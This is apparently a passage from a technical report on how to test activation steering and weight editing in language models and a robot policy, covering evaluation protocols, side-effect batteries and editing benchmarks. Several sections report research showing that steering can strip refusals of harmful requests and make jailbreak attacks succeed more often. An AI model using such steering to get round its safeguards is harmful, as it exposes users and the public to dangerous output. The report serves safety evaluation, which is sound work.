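Experiments on language models suggest that an owner can't rely on somebody else's successful test of the same steering method. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, many more than the original studies had used. Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. Normally a model learns from a few examples to answer, say, a country with its capital or a word with its opposite. With these methods, engineers record the activations that the examples produce, turn them into a vector, and insert it when the model gets a question with no examples. *Function vectors* are added to the model's activations, and *task vectors* replace them.

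If the vector works, the model should answer about as accurately as it does with five examples. Da Silva and colleagues counted how many combinations of model and task reached 90% of that accuracy. Function vectors reached this threshold in only 20% of combinations with the default settings, and in 52% after a search over layers, strengths and the parts of the network used to build the vector. Task vectors reached it in 35%.

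Even the 52% is too high, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the best score for each combination from a search that covers about 2,000 settings for a 32-layer model. They tested on 50 word pairs, so some of those best scores will have been lucky. The best layer and strength also varied across models and tasks, and no difference in architecture clearly explained why. Häon and colleagues similarly found that a neuron's meaning can shift between robot models and tasks. A new version of the arm's policy therefore needs its own search and test, even if it has neurons that promote "slow".

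In vector addition, the steering vector is an average of many differences between pairs of activations. Before any trial, engineers can quickly check how closely those differences point in the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more likely to succeed when they did. Poor agreement is a reason to look for a better direction, but engineers still need to run a trial even if the differences agree well.

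### The right result for the wrong reason

Steering can pass a test without producing the intended behaviour. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, for example, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. "Alice is married to Bob", for instance, contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model recognized none of the 4,957 contradictions. When they added a steering vector on those questions only, it got every one right.

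Steering with the same vector reduced the model's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions where the correct answer was that the statement follows. In a sample of 500, the steered model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. The vector had mostly made the model more inclined to give that answer, whatever the question. Directly raising the score of "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering on three other sets of reasoning problems. Steering only the final answer word corrected all the errors, while steering the model only as it wrote out its reasoning corrected none of them.

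The steering vector appeared to repair the model only because it pointed towards an answer. A random-vector baseline would not have exposed this, because random vectors of the same size had no effect. A vector that Yuan and Vlachos computed after shuffling the success and failure labels also appeared to repair the model.

The main result comes from one small model, and the results reported for different steering strengths are inconsistent. According to the text, every strength that repairs contradictions also damages the other answers, but a table lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. This inconsistency doesn't affect the drop from 99.6% to 40.4% at the chosen strength of 1.5.

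The arm could have a similar problem. Models such as π0-FAST output numbered codes that stand for movements, much as a language model outputs words. In the robot tests, four of the top ten outputs of one "slow" neuron are movement codes, so fixing that neuron at 10 may work partly by favouring certain movements regardless of the scene. Engineers could check this by raising the scores of those codes directly and seeing whether the arm behaves the same way. They could also steer the arm during a movement it already performs slowly, such as lowering a toy the last few centimetres. If the steering controls speed, the arm should still complete the movement.

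The activations used for steering may also encode a location instead of a concept. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a robot policy's activations during one task and inserted them during another. On a real arm, this made the robot switch to the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs with the arm in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. It never switched without the insertion or with a random direction. But when they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 runs, and closed on air or whatever block was there. Replacing so many activations is a much larger intervention than fixing six neurons, but a "slow" vector built from runs with the toy always in the same spot could have the same problem. Moving the toy before relying on the vector would test for this.

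### A protocol for the slow arm

The trials should run the steered actions on the real arm with nobody in reach. The engineers should decide beforehand what to measure. The behaviour statement limits the gripper's speed throughout the carry, so they need the highest speed in each run as well as the average. An arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second half the time and stands still the other half averages 0.25, the limit in the statement, even though it repeatedly moves at twice that speed. They should also record the time to the plate, the number and length of pauses, and whether the toy arrived. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that steering a single feature can change a robot's motion in ways that a count of successes and failures misses, so measuring task success alone is not enough. Effects outside the task, such as a language model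 no longer refusing harmful requests, need separate tests.

Each steered run needs comparison runs from the same starting positions, some unsteered and others steered with random groups of neurons. The random groups need to come from the same layers as the chosen neurons and have a similar average effect on the layer's output. With 19 random groups, "slow" neurons that were no better than a random group would have only a 1 in 20 chance of slowing the arm the most.

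The instruction baseline should include several natural requests, such as "put the seal on the blue plate slowly". For speed, a second baseline is to leave the network unaltered and have the controller play its movements back more slowly. If either works as well as steering, the owner has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of altering the network.

Engineers should first run the steering code without changing anything, to check that the code itself does no harm, and then raise the strength in simulation until the task breaks down. Babu and colleagues found that success in height steering fell by 44 percentage points between strengths of 10 and 20, but they tested nothing in between, so their results cannot show how close to 10 the danger begins. Engineers should take smaller steps wherever success starts to fall and choose a strength well below that point. They should also prevent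 operators from exceeding the chosen strength, since the behaviour statement already includes the possibility that a supervisor will turn it up.

Tests of methods that steer only at certain moments also need a log of the steering strength at every step. For example, *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers a robot policy only when its recent activity resembles that of past failures. If the steering never switches on during a run, that run tests only the base system, so the log is needed to identify which runs tested the steering.

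Once the engineers have chosen the neurons, layers and strength, they should keep those settings unchanged and run the final test on new trials. Suppose they try six strengths, ten runs each, and the true success rate is 70% at every one. There is still a 62% chance that at least one strength will succeed in nine or ten of its runs. Reporting that score as the strength's reliability would overstate it, and ten runs are too few for a precise estimate anyway.

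Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the two stages apart in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*. They steered robots towards completing tasks rather than towards a speed or height. For each task, they used 15 runs to build the steering and choose its settings, then tested it on 30 more runs with new arrangements of objects. The slow arm's final test should likewise use new toy positions within the stated operating domain. If the arm fails, the engineers can change the steering strength and try again, but the failed runs then become tuning data, and the next final test needs new runs.

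## Measuring what else steering changes

Steering that slows the arm as intended may also loosen its grip or change how it responds to other instructions. Researchers have measured such side effects mainly in language models, which can answer thousands of test questions in the time a robot takes to carry a few toys. The arm's policy was developed from a similar network, so steering it probably has similar side effects, though their size may differ.

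### Why one direction moves several behaviours

Suppose that part of the arm's network has only two activations, x and y, and that later layers use them to set three things:

slowness = x

looseness of grip = 0.6x + 0.8y

carrying height = y

Engineers steer the arm by adding 5 to x. Slowness and looseness both depend on x, so slowness rises by 5 and looseness rises by 0.6 × 5 = 3. As a result, the arm slows down but also drops more toys.

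If the engineers notice the looser grip, they can cancel it by also subtracting 3.75 from y, since 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0. The arm is still slow and its grip is back to normal, but its carrying height, which the original steering did not change, has now fallen by 3.75. Two activations cannot represent three behaviours independently, so correcting one changes another.

Real networks have thousands of activations in each layer, which leaves much more room for different concepts. They may represent more concepts than they have activations by giving the concepts partly overlapping directions. Researchers call this *superposition*. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SteeringSafety* that superposition could explain the side effects they measured, but they stress that their experiments do not establish this.

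Written instructions have side effects too. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that language models asked to make a text harder to read also made it more formal. The comparison between steering and written instructions should therefore cover the side effects of both.

### How large the side effects are

In 2024, Anthropic reported an early case of steering causing side effects, when it tried to reduce social bias in a language model by steering *features*, which are directions that a second network picks out and that seem to represent recognizable concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally alter others. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) cites it as evidence that feature steering can degrade a model's abilities. Later studies have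 measured side effects more systematically and found them with many other steering methods.

The benchmark that Siu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, uses 18 datasets to cover nine aspects of safety. They applied five steering methods to three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The steering had one of three goals: to stop the model refusing harmful requests, to reduce hallucinations (claims that are false or contradict the given text), or to reduce bias. They then tested everything else. Their measure of side effects, *entanglement*, is the typical size of the change across the n datasets that the steering was not meant to affect:

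entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ]

Squaring stops improvements and losses from cancelling each other out. The table gives the average results in percentage points. "Social behaviours" covers flattering agreement with the user, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations.

| Goal of the steering | Social behaviours | Commonsense morality | Refusal of harmful requests | Reasoning |
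|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | 12.9 | 9.7 | (target) | 0.9 |
| Reduce hallucinations | 4.2 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reduce bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Reasoning scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed most of the damage. Some individual effects were also much larger than the averages. Social behaviours got worse by up to 76%, and removing refusals reduced scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%.

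Steering against hallucinations also changed the models' political answers. Gemma-2-2B moved to the left and Llama-3.1-8B to the right. The abstract in the *SteeringSafety* paper gives the largest shifts as 28% to the left and 25% to the right, while the abstract on the conference website gives 19% and 21%. Either way, a test on one model would not have predicted even the direction of the change in the other.

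Of the 990 side effects of steering that Siu and colleagues classified, 515 made the model worse, 343 made it better and 132 made no difference. The harmful changes tended to be larger, and they accounted for 84% of the sum of the squared changes.

The largest figures come from removing refusals, which few owners would want to do. The figures for social behaviours are fairly rough, because another language model judged the answers and each test had only about 110 prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the score by almost a percentage point.

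### Effects that run one way

In the two-activation example, steering towards a looser grip also raises slowness. The direction that loosens the grip is (0.6, 0.8), so moving 5 units along it adds 3 to x and raises slowness by 3. Steering towards slowness raised looseness by the same amount.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* that influence in real models is often one-sided. They studied five categories of request that a model should refuse, including requests for copyrighted, sexual and deceptive material. For each category, they compared the model's activations under instructions to comply and under instructions to refuse, and found the two directions along which the difference varied most. They then removed those directions from the activations and measured how much the model's preference for refusing over complying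 changed.

In Llama-3-8B, removing a category's own directions moved that preference by an average of 4.06 on a logarithmic scale within the category and by 3.71, or 91% as much, in the other four. Removing random directions had an effect about 300 times smaller. The one-sidedness was clear in Gemma-2-9B, where removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected sexual and otherwise harmful requests, but removing the directions for those requests had little effect on deceptive ones.

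The removed directions still contained the model's general signal for refusing or complying, which helps to explain both the wide spread and the one-sidedness. Sharma and colleagues found strong effects mainly when two categories overlapped and the removed directions were also closely aligned with the final decision. They saw broadly similar patterns in tests on flattery.

There is only weak evidence that such overlaps predict which other behaviours steering will change. The correlation between overlap and effect was about 0.35 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so overlap explained only about 12% of the variation. It was 0.21 in a Gemma model, and a Mistral model showed a different pattern. Overlap can help engineers decide what to test first, but a low value is not a reason to skip a test.

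### Scores that conceal a side effect

Combining several measurements into one score can make a side effect look like success. In 2025, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering meant to suppress social stereotypes in pretrained models and in fine-tuned models, which have had further training for particular uses. Steering worked as intended in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the combined score did not reveal the difference. This is worrying because most models people use are fine-tuned.

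The bias test StereoSet, which *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes, illustrates how this can happen. Each question offers a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an irrelevant word, such as "soft", "determined" and "fish". A combined score rewards the model both for choosing relevant words and for choosing evenly between the two relevant ones. In simplified form, if R is the percentage of relevant choices and s is the percentage of those that are stereotypes,

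combined score = R × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

Suppose a model picks 48 stereotypes, 32 anti-stereotypes and 20 irrelevant words in 100 questions. Then R is 80, s is 60, and the score is 64. After steering, it picks 57, 38 and 5. R rises to 95 and s stays at 60, so the score rises to 76. The model now picks stereotypes more often, but the higher score makes the steering appear to have reduced bias.

Entanglement has a similar weakness. A value of 10 over nine datasets could mean that every score changed by 10 points, or that one changed by 30 and the rest did not change.

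### Steering and the refusal of harmful requests

Steering can weaken a model's refusals even when its purpose is unrelated to refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering in directions that represented harmless concepts had comparable effects.

This is compatible with the result of Sharma and colleagues, who found that removing random directions had almost no effect, because steering usually adds directions instead. Removing two random directions from a layer with 4,096 activations takes away on average only about 0.05% of the activations' squared length, whereas an added vector can be as large as the engineers choose.

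The loss is worse when somebody is trying to get around the model's safeguards. *Steering Externalities* reports that steering models towards harmless goals, such as truthfulness, better reasoning or fewer needless refusals, raised the success rate of such attacks to over 80% on standard tests.

Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing innocent requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. On plainly harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B had a safety score of 97% before steering, and none of the five steering methods reduced it by more than 10 points. When the harmful requests came with text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, its score was 55% before steering and between 25% and 36% afterwards.

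One of the five methods makes the steering direction perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusals, much as the engineers in the two-activation example cancelled the effect on grip. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 3 points on plain requests but 25 points under attack. Goyal and Daumé plausibly suggest that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering that makes the model readier to answer the harmless ones also makes it readier to answer the disguised ones.

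### Weaker and more selective steering

An obvious way to reduce side effects is to steer less. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompts and further training, on two Gemma models. They found that side effects generally grew with the target effect as the strength increased. Weak steering sometimes improved other scores. Reversing the direction removed or reversed those gains, so they came from the particular direction rather than from small disturbances in general.

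*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measures how much steering changes the next-word probabilities of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It uses *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. At strengths of 10, 20 and 40, the divergence was 0.019, 0.076 and 0.303, so doubling the strength roughly quadrupled it. Steering in a matched random direction produced more than half as much divergence at each strength, which suggests that much of the change came from the strength of the steering rather than its direction.

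Many teams set a limit on divergence. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting whose average divergence on ordinary requests was above 0.1. When they dropped this limit, steering against refusals and hallucinations became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

The limit is a useful first screen, but it guarantees little. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which is about 0.22 for a divergence of 0.1. The earlier bound on the difference in failure rates multiplies the average total variation by the number of steps. Even if the limit held at every word, that bound would exceed 1 after five words and would no longer rule anything out.

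*Conditional steering*, like SteerAct, switches on only when activations resemble a stored pattern, so it can leave inputs that don't need steering unchanged. In *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025), the gate that controls the steering stayed nearly shut on neutral texts, with an average weight of 0.08. Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering removed refusals as effectively as steering without a divergence limit, but its side effects were close to those of steering with a limit.

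It worked less well for bias, because the questions about bias resembled ordinary requests and the gate opened too often. When Siu and colleagues used conditional steering to reduce one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the model still refused fewer harmful requests, became much more biased and did worse on moral questions. A gate also does not prevent side effects while it is open. For the slow arm, it could protect tasks that do not need slowness, but not the grip during a slow carry.

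A well-written prompt may be the best alternative to steering. No steering method Yang and colleagues tested had a stronger target effect than their best prompting method without also having larger side effects overall. Their overall figure gives equal weight to eleven measurements, so an owner who cares mostly about one might rank the methods differently. Steering still makes sense when no prompt can produce a strong enough effect.

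### Choosing the tests and tolerances

A *side-effect battery* is a fixed set of tests that engineers run on both the base system and the steered one. It tests first for the hazards in the behaviour statement. It also needs to test behaviours close to the target, which general ability tests can miss, and some general abilities, which strong steering can damage. For the slow arm, the battery might look like this, again with illustrative numbers.

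| Behaviour | Test | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | Carry the heaviest and most slippery listed toys | At most 1 extra drop in 200 carries |
| Choice of object | Name one of two toys in view | At most 1 percentage point more wrong choices |
| Path | Carry past a dummy hand | Comes no more than 1 centimetre closer than the base arm |
| Other tasks | Give every other instruction on the list | Success falls by at most 3 percentage points |
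| Ending a task | Watch the arm for a minute after it delivers the toy | No new movement |

Engineers should test a language model on harmful requests, both plain and with known attacks, and on flattery, bias, factual accuracy and reasoning. They should count invalid answers separately. In the standard runs on Llama-3.1-8B, about two-thirds of the answers to the political questions were not among the permitted options. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the options, which shows which options the model favours but not what it would write.

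The tests should also cover the whole operating domain. Yang and colleagues steered a 2-billion-parameter model with a simple difference of averages and scored its answers from 0 to 2. The target effect was about 0.31 points both in English and in four other languages, but fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the others. Testing only in English would have missed more than half of the fluency loss in the other languages. The equivalent for the arm would be to vary the lighting and reword the listed instructions.

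Engineers should set each tolerance before the tests, according to how much harm a change could do. A test that finds "no significant change" does not show that the change is tolerable. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, a general-knowledge score on 1,000 questions fell from 42.3% to 40.0% with steering at a strength of 20. The drop is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a fall of 6 points. If the tolerance is 3 points, the result is inconclusive and the engineers need to test more questions.

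A better rule, called *non-inferiority* in drug trials, is to pass a behaviour only if the whole plausible range of change lies within the tolerance. Comparing the steered and unsteered versions question by question narrows that range. If steering makes 30 right answers out of 1,000 wrong and 30 wrong answers right, the standard error of the difference is √60/1,000, or about 0.8 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples would give about 2.2 points. Each behaviour should have to pass on its own, so that better reasoning cannot make up for more dropped toys.

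### Handling many comparisons

With 40 independent tests at the usual 5% level, steering that changes nothing has an 87% chance of showing at least one "significant" change. Siu and colleagues deal with this by controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the changes they report. The most common procedure starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if steering had changed nothing. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the first k changes.

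This procedure is suitable for exploring what steering does, but it is a poor basis for approval because it makes real harm harder to detect. An approval rule should instead require 95% confidence that every behaviour is within its tolerance. If one behaviour is outside its tolerance, its test will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. The whole battery passes only if every test passes, so it too will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time and needs no correction for the number of tests.

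Requiring steering to pass every test can rule out harmless steering. If harmless steering has a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, it has only a 13% chance of passing all 40. The remedy is to make the tests larger rather than loosen the tolerances.

That guarantee covers a single steering setting. Engineers who try many settings and keep whichever one passes need to run a new battery of tests on it, along with new trials of the target effect. Similar results at many settings can't replace these new tests. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) points out that its 159 steering configurations share models, baselines and test items, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 159 separate experiments would be.

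### Behaviours without a test

Passing a battery shows only that the tested behaviours stayed within their tolerances under the tested conditions. In the two-activation example, the corrected steering would pass a battery that measured only speed and grip, even though the correction made the arm carry toys lower. Engineers who keep adjusting a direction until it passes may likewise be shifting the disturbance into untested behaviours, so it is sensible to hide some tests from whoever tunes the steering.

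Searching for changes that nobody predicted also helps. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They give the original and altered models the same prompts, grouped by topic, and a third model proposes a description of how the answers differ. Another model then has to use that description to identify which of the two models wrote each answer to new prompts. They report only the descriptions that pass this test after a correction for false discoveries.

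To test the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personalities, such as a particular political or moral outlook. In every run, the search identified the personality from at least one topic unrelated to it, and on average from 65% of those topics. But an instruction to adopt a personality probably affects many answers, so it is easier to find than a side effect that appears only in rare situations. Pope and colleagues also applied the method to retrained and edited models, but not to models changed by activation steering.

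## Testing a model after its weights have been edited

Most research on weight editing is about changing individual facts in language models, usually because a fact is wrong or out of date and retraining would cost too much. Each edit stays in the model and later edits build on it, so a reviewer has to test the whole series as well as each edit.

### How an edit changes one fact

One entry in the test set used in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pairs the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola", the answer the edit is meant to make the model give.

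The most widely used editing methods treat a feed-forward layer as a store of key-value pairs. In the sum a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ, the *key* k is the list of activations a, and the *value* is the layer's output. If W is the table whose columns are the w's, the value is Wk. The edit then has four steps:

1. Find the layer and the word that most strongly determine the answer. The word is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Stern".
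2. Run the question through the model and record the key k at that word.
3. Search for a value v* that would make the rest of the network answer "Horacio Coppola".
4. Change W so that k produces v*, while disturbing as little as possible the values of many other keys sampled from ordinary text.

ROME, a method from 2022, carries out the last step with the formula

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

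where C = K₀K₀ᵀ and the columns of K₀ are the sampled keys. Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v*, as intended. For any other key q, the value changes by

(v* − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The second factor measures how much q overlaps with k. If it is zero, the value for q stays the same, and if it is 0.1, that value receives a tenth of the change. Including C⁻¹ shrinks the overlap along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

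The update has *rank one*, which means every column of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, the table for one layer holds about 58.7 million numbers, but two lists totalling 18,432 numbers describe the whole update.

Small updates can still do harm if there are many of them. Suppose each of 1,000 edits shifts the value of an unrelated key by 1% of a full edit. The shifts add up to about a third of a full edit if they point in random directions, but to ten full edits if they all point the same way.

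MEMIT, from 2023, installs many facts in one calculation and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, from 2025, is designed to protect other knowledge more strictly by confining the update to directions in which the sampled keys have almost no component. If that component were exactly zero, the update would not change those keys' values. But AlphaEdit estimates the directions from a limited sample, so the protection is only approximate, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out.

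The restriction on edit directions may also contribute very little. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's default settings rule out only a few dozen directions in a layer of Llama-3-8B, and that switching the restriction off hardly affected the results. Most of the protection came from a separate penalty on large updates. A stricter restriction protected other facts better but made the edits themselves fail more often. The edited model therefore still needs testing, even when there is a proof that an ideal version of the method preserves other knowledge.

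### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Researchers usually score an edit on three properties:

- *Efficacy* is whether the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, "To whom was Grete Stern married?"
- *Generalization* is whether it also gives the new answer to a rewording, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" The key at "Stern" depends on the words before it, so a rewording produces a somewhat different key.
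- *Locality* is whether unrelated answers stay the same. Asked when the clock tower in London was built, the model should still answer 1859.

Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and locality "specificity". Scoring rules also differ, and some are very lenient. Yang, Fu and colleagues, for example, count an edit as effective if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. An edit would pass if the model gave "Horacio Coppola" a probability of 2% and the old answer 1%, even though it would almost always say something else.

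### How the usual test inflates success

For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They applied six editing methods to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using only questions that the model had answered wrongly. Each edit started from the original model, so the edits could not interfere with each other.

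One study compared two ways of testing an edited model. The usual test words the question exactly as the edit did and leaves out the instructions that a real application would add. It also uses *teacher forcing*, which means supplying the correct earlier words before the model predicts each new one. If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Carlos", the test replaces this with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word, so the model can still get credit for "Coppola". The test also cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for partial matches.

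In the realistic test, the model receives task instructions, builds on its own earlier output as it writes, and ends the answer itself. Another language model then evaluates the whole answer.

Average success on the new questions was 95.6% in the usual test and 38.9% in the realistic one. (The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for one of the three models.) On two older benchmarks, the averages fell from about 96% to 44% and 56%, so the difficulty of the new questions explains only a small part of the drop. Two methods that hardly ever worked under realistic conditions lower these averages. ROME and MEMIT did better, scoring between 55% and 69% on the new questions, though still far below their usual scores.

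To find out why success dropped, Yang, Sun and colleagues changed the test one feature at a time, using 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add task instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Stop teacher forcing | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
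| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Letting the model continue past its answer caused the biggest drop. In one case, the edited model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Other answers repeated the right name over and over, which might be tolerable in some applications.

Teacher forcing can give an unedited model a fairly high score. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama-3-8B on the answers they planned to install. It scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without it. After editing with AlphaEdit, it scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. A report on an edit should therefore always include the unedited model's score on the same test.

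Some researchers have changed their practice since then. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses answers that the model generates by itself as a core measure. But *FisherEdit*, also from 2026, still relies on comparing the probabilities of two given answers, so recent papers do not necessarily use realistic tests.

### Facts that should change with the edit

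*Ripple effects* are the other changes that should follow from an edit. An edit that inserts the fact that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola should also change the model's answer about Coppola's wife to Stern. There is no particular reason to expect this from a rank-one edit, because it changes the value for the key at "Stern", while a question about Coppola's wife uses the key at "Coppola".

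The omission could be dangerous in a system that people rely on for safety. Suppose workers ask a language model about lifting equipment, and the developer edits the model to change one crane's maximum load from 5 tonnes to 4. The model may state the new limit and still approve a lift of 4.5 tonnes.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two test sets for such failures, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which contain questions about consequences of the edited fact, including ones that take several steps of reasoning. *SAKE* (2025) found the same problem in audio models. After several edits in a row to the models' knowledge of sounds, most editing methods did worse than a random baseline on questions that required applying the new knowledge.

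Adding the word "not" to a prompt can be enough to make an edited model answer wrongly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on four datasets. In one example, they edited a model to give English instead of French as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this kind of test, and all did much worse when the model was asked whether the new fact was true or false.

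The four steps help explain this. The editor changes the value at "Darrieux", which a model that processes text from left to right computes before it reaches "not". The altered value is therefore the same in both sentences, and only later parts of the network can take the negation into account. Language models sometimes mishandle negation even without editing, so this test also needs the unedited model's score for comparison.

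A model can also generate the new answer without preferring it to the old one. Gu and colleagues gave edited models multiple-choice questions that included both answers. With UltraEdit, which Gu helped develop, the model produced the new answer 58.5% of the time when asked directly but chose it only 37.3% of the time. The unedited model chose it 33.7% of the time. With AlphaEdit, the model chose it 79.4% of the time.

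The opposite failure is that an edit changes too much about its subject. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Olmo-3-7B, Yang, Fu and colleagues measured a locality of 72.8% on a standard benchmark but only 33.4% on RippleEdits, which includes questions on other facts about the edited subject. By their scoring rule, the model gave the newly installed answer a higher probability than the correct one in two-thirds of the RippleEdits questions. The overlap formula would predict this, since different questions about one person are likely to have similar keys. Questions about unrelated subjects, such as a London clock tower, would not reveal this failure.

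### Damage from many edits

In 2024, some of the team behind *The Mirage of Model Editing* reported that a few edits could make a model collapse. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that long series of edits led to forgetting that was gradual at first and then catastrophic.

The *Mirage* experiments confirmed the problem under realistic testing. After Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the new answer to at most 0.2% of the questions. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method they tested in batches reached 30%.

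Editing many facts at once also has limits. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, installed up to 10,000 facts at once in Llama-2-7B. MEMIT's efficacy fell from 96.2% for a single edit to 38.1% for 10,000, and AlphaEdit's fell from 98.0% to 12.1%. With thousands of edits, both methods also severely damaged the model's arithmetic and reasoning. Their own method kept an efficacy of 97.9%. It is closer to steering than to weight editing, because it leaves the weights unchanged and uses a small trained network to replace the model's internal representation of an edited name. On Mistral-7B, however, it preserved only 50.4% of related facts at 10,000 edits.

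A model can lose much of its general ability while efficacy, the usual measure of edit success, stays at 100%. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models kept 100% efficacy but scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One of them was a Qwen model edited with AlphaEdit. *FisherEdit* also reports 100% efficacy for that combination after 1,000 edits, but efficacy alone is weak evidence that the rest of the model still works. Anand used a smaller sample than usual to estimate which directions to protect, which may have made the damage worse.

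Anand also found that the MEMIT edits made the Qwen model worse at choosing which document to rely on. When it had to answer questions about unedited facts using a correct, an outdated and a misleading document, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%, although its MMLU score fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. This is a stress test, since real searches rarely return such a mixture, but the result still matters for a model that reads manuals or incident reports.

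A model damaged by editing can look safer. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, found that the editing method ROME cut the share of Llama-3.1's answers containing an invented package from 83% to 16%. However, the edited model had mostly stopped recommending packages, and the share of answers containing any real package fell from 81.5% to 1.1%.

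Newer editing methods seem to preserve a model's abilities through more edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, traced the collapse to damage in the directions along which a weight table stretches its input most. They report that protecting those directions substantially preserves general abilities over up to 20,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that language understanding remained stable after 10,000 edits with another approach, while models edited with some rival methods deteriorated after a few thousand.

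Most of these comparisons come from teams proposing their own method, and that method usually wins. These teams also choose the settings for the rival methods. For example, Gu and colleagues, who were not proposing a new editor, found that Llama-3-8B generated the new answer 72.5% of the time after editing with RLEdit. *FisherEdit* reports an efficacy of 24.2% for RLEdit on the same model, even though its scoring rule is more lenient. The two teams used different datasets, but the gap is large enough that a reviewer should not choose an editor from a published ranking alone.

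### Three levels of side-effect tests

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edit a model to stop it from reproducing passages of its training text. They find neurons that promote the next word of a passage and change each neuron's w so that the neuron no longer promotes that word, leaving its activation a unchanged. They then test for side effects at three levels, which would also suit the crane edit.

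| Level | Test by Hakimi and colleagues | Equivalent for the crane |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby | Other texts in which the suppressed word is correct | Other cranes whose limit really is 5 tonnes, and other facts about the edited crane |
| Random | Change in next-word probabilities on unrelated text | The same measurement on random pages from manuals |
| General | Text prediction, commonsense, science and factual questions | The same tests, plus arithmetic with loads |

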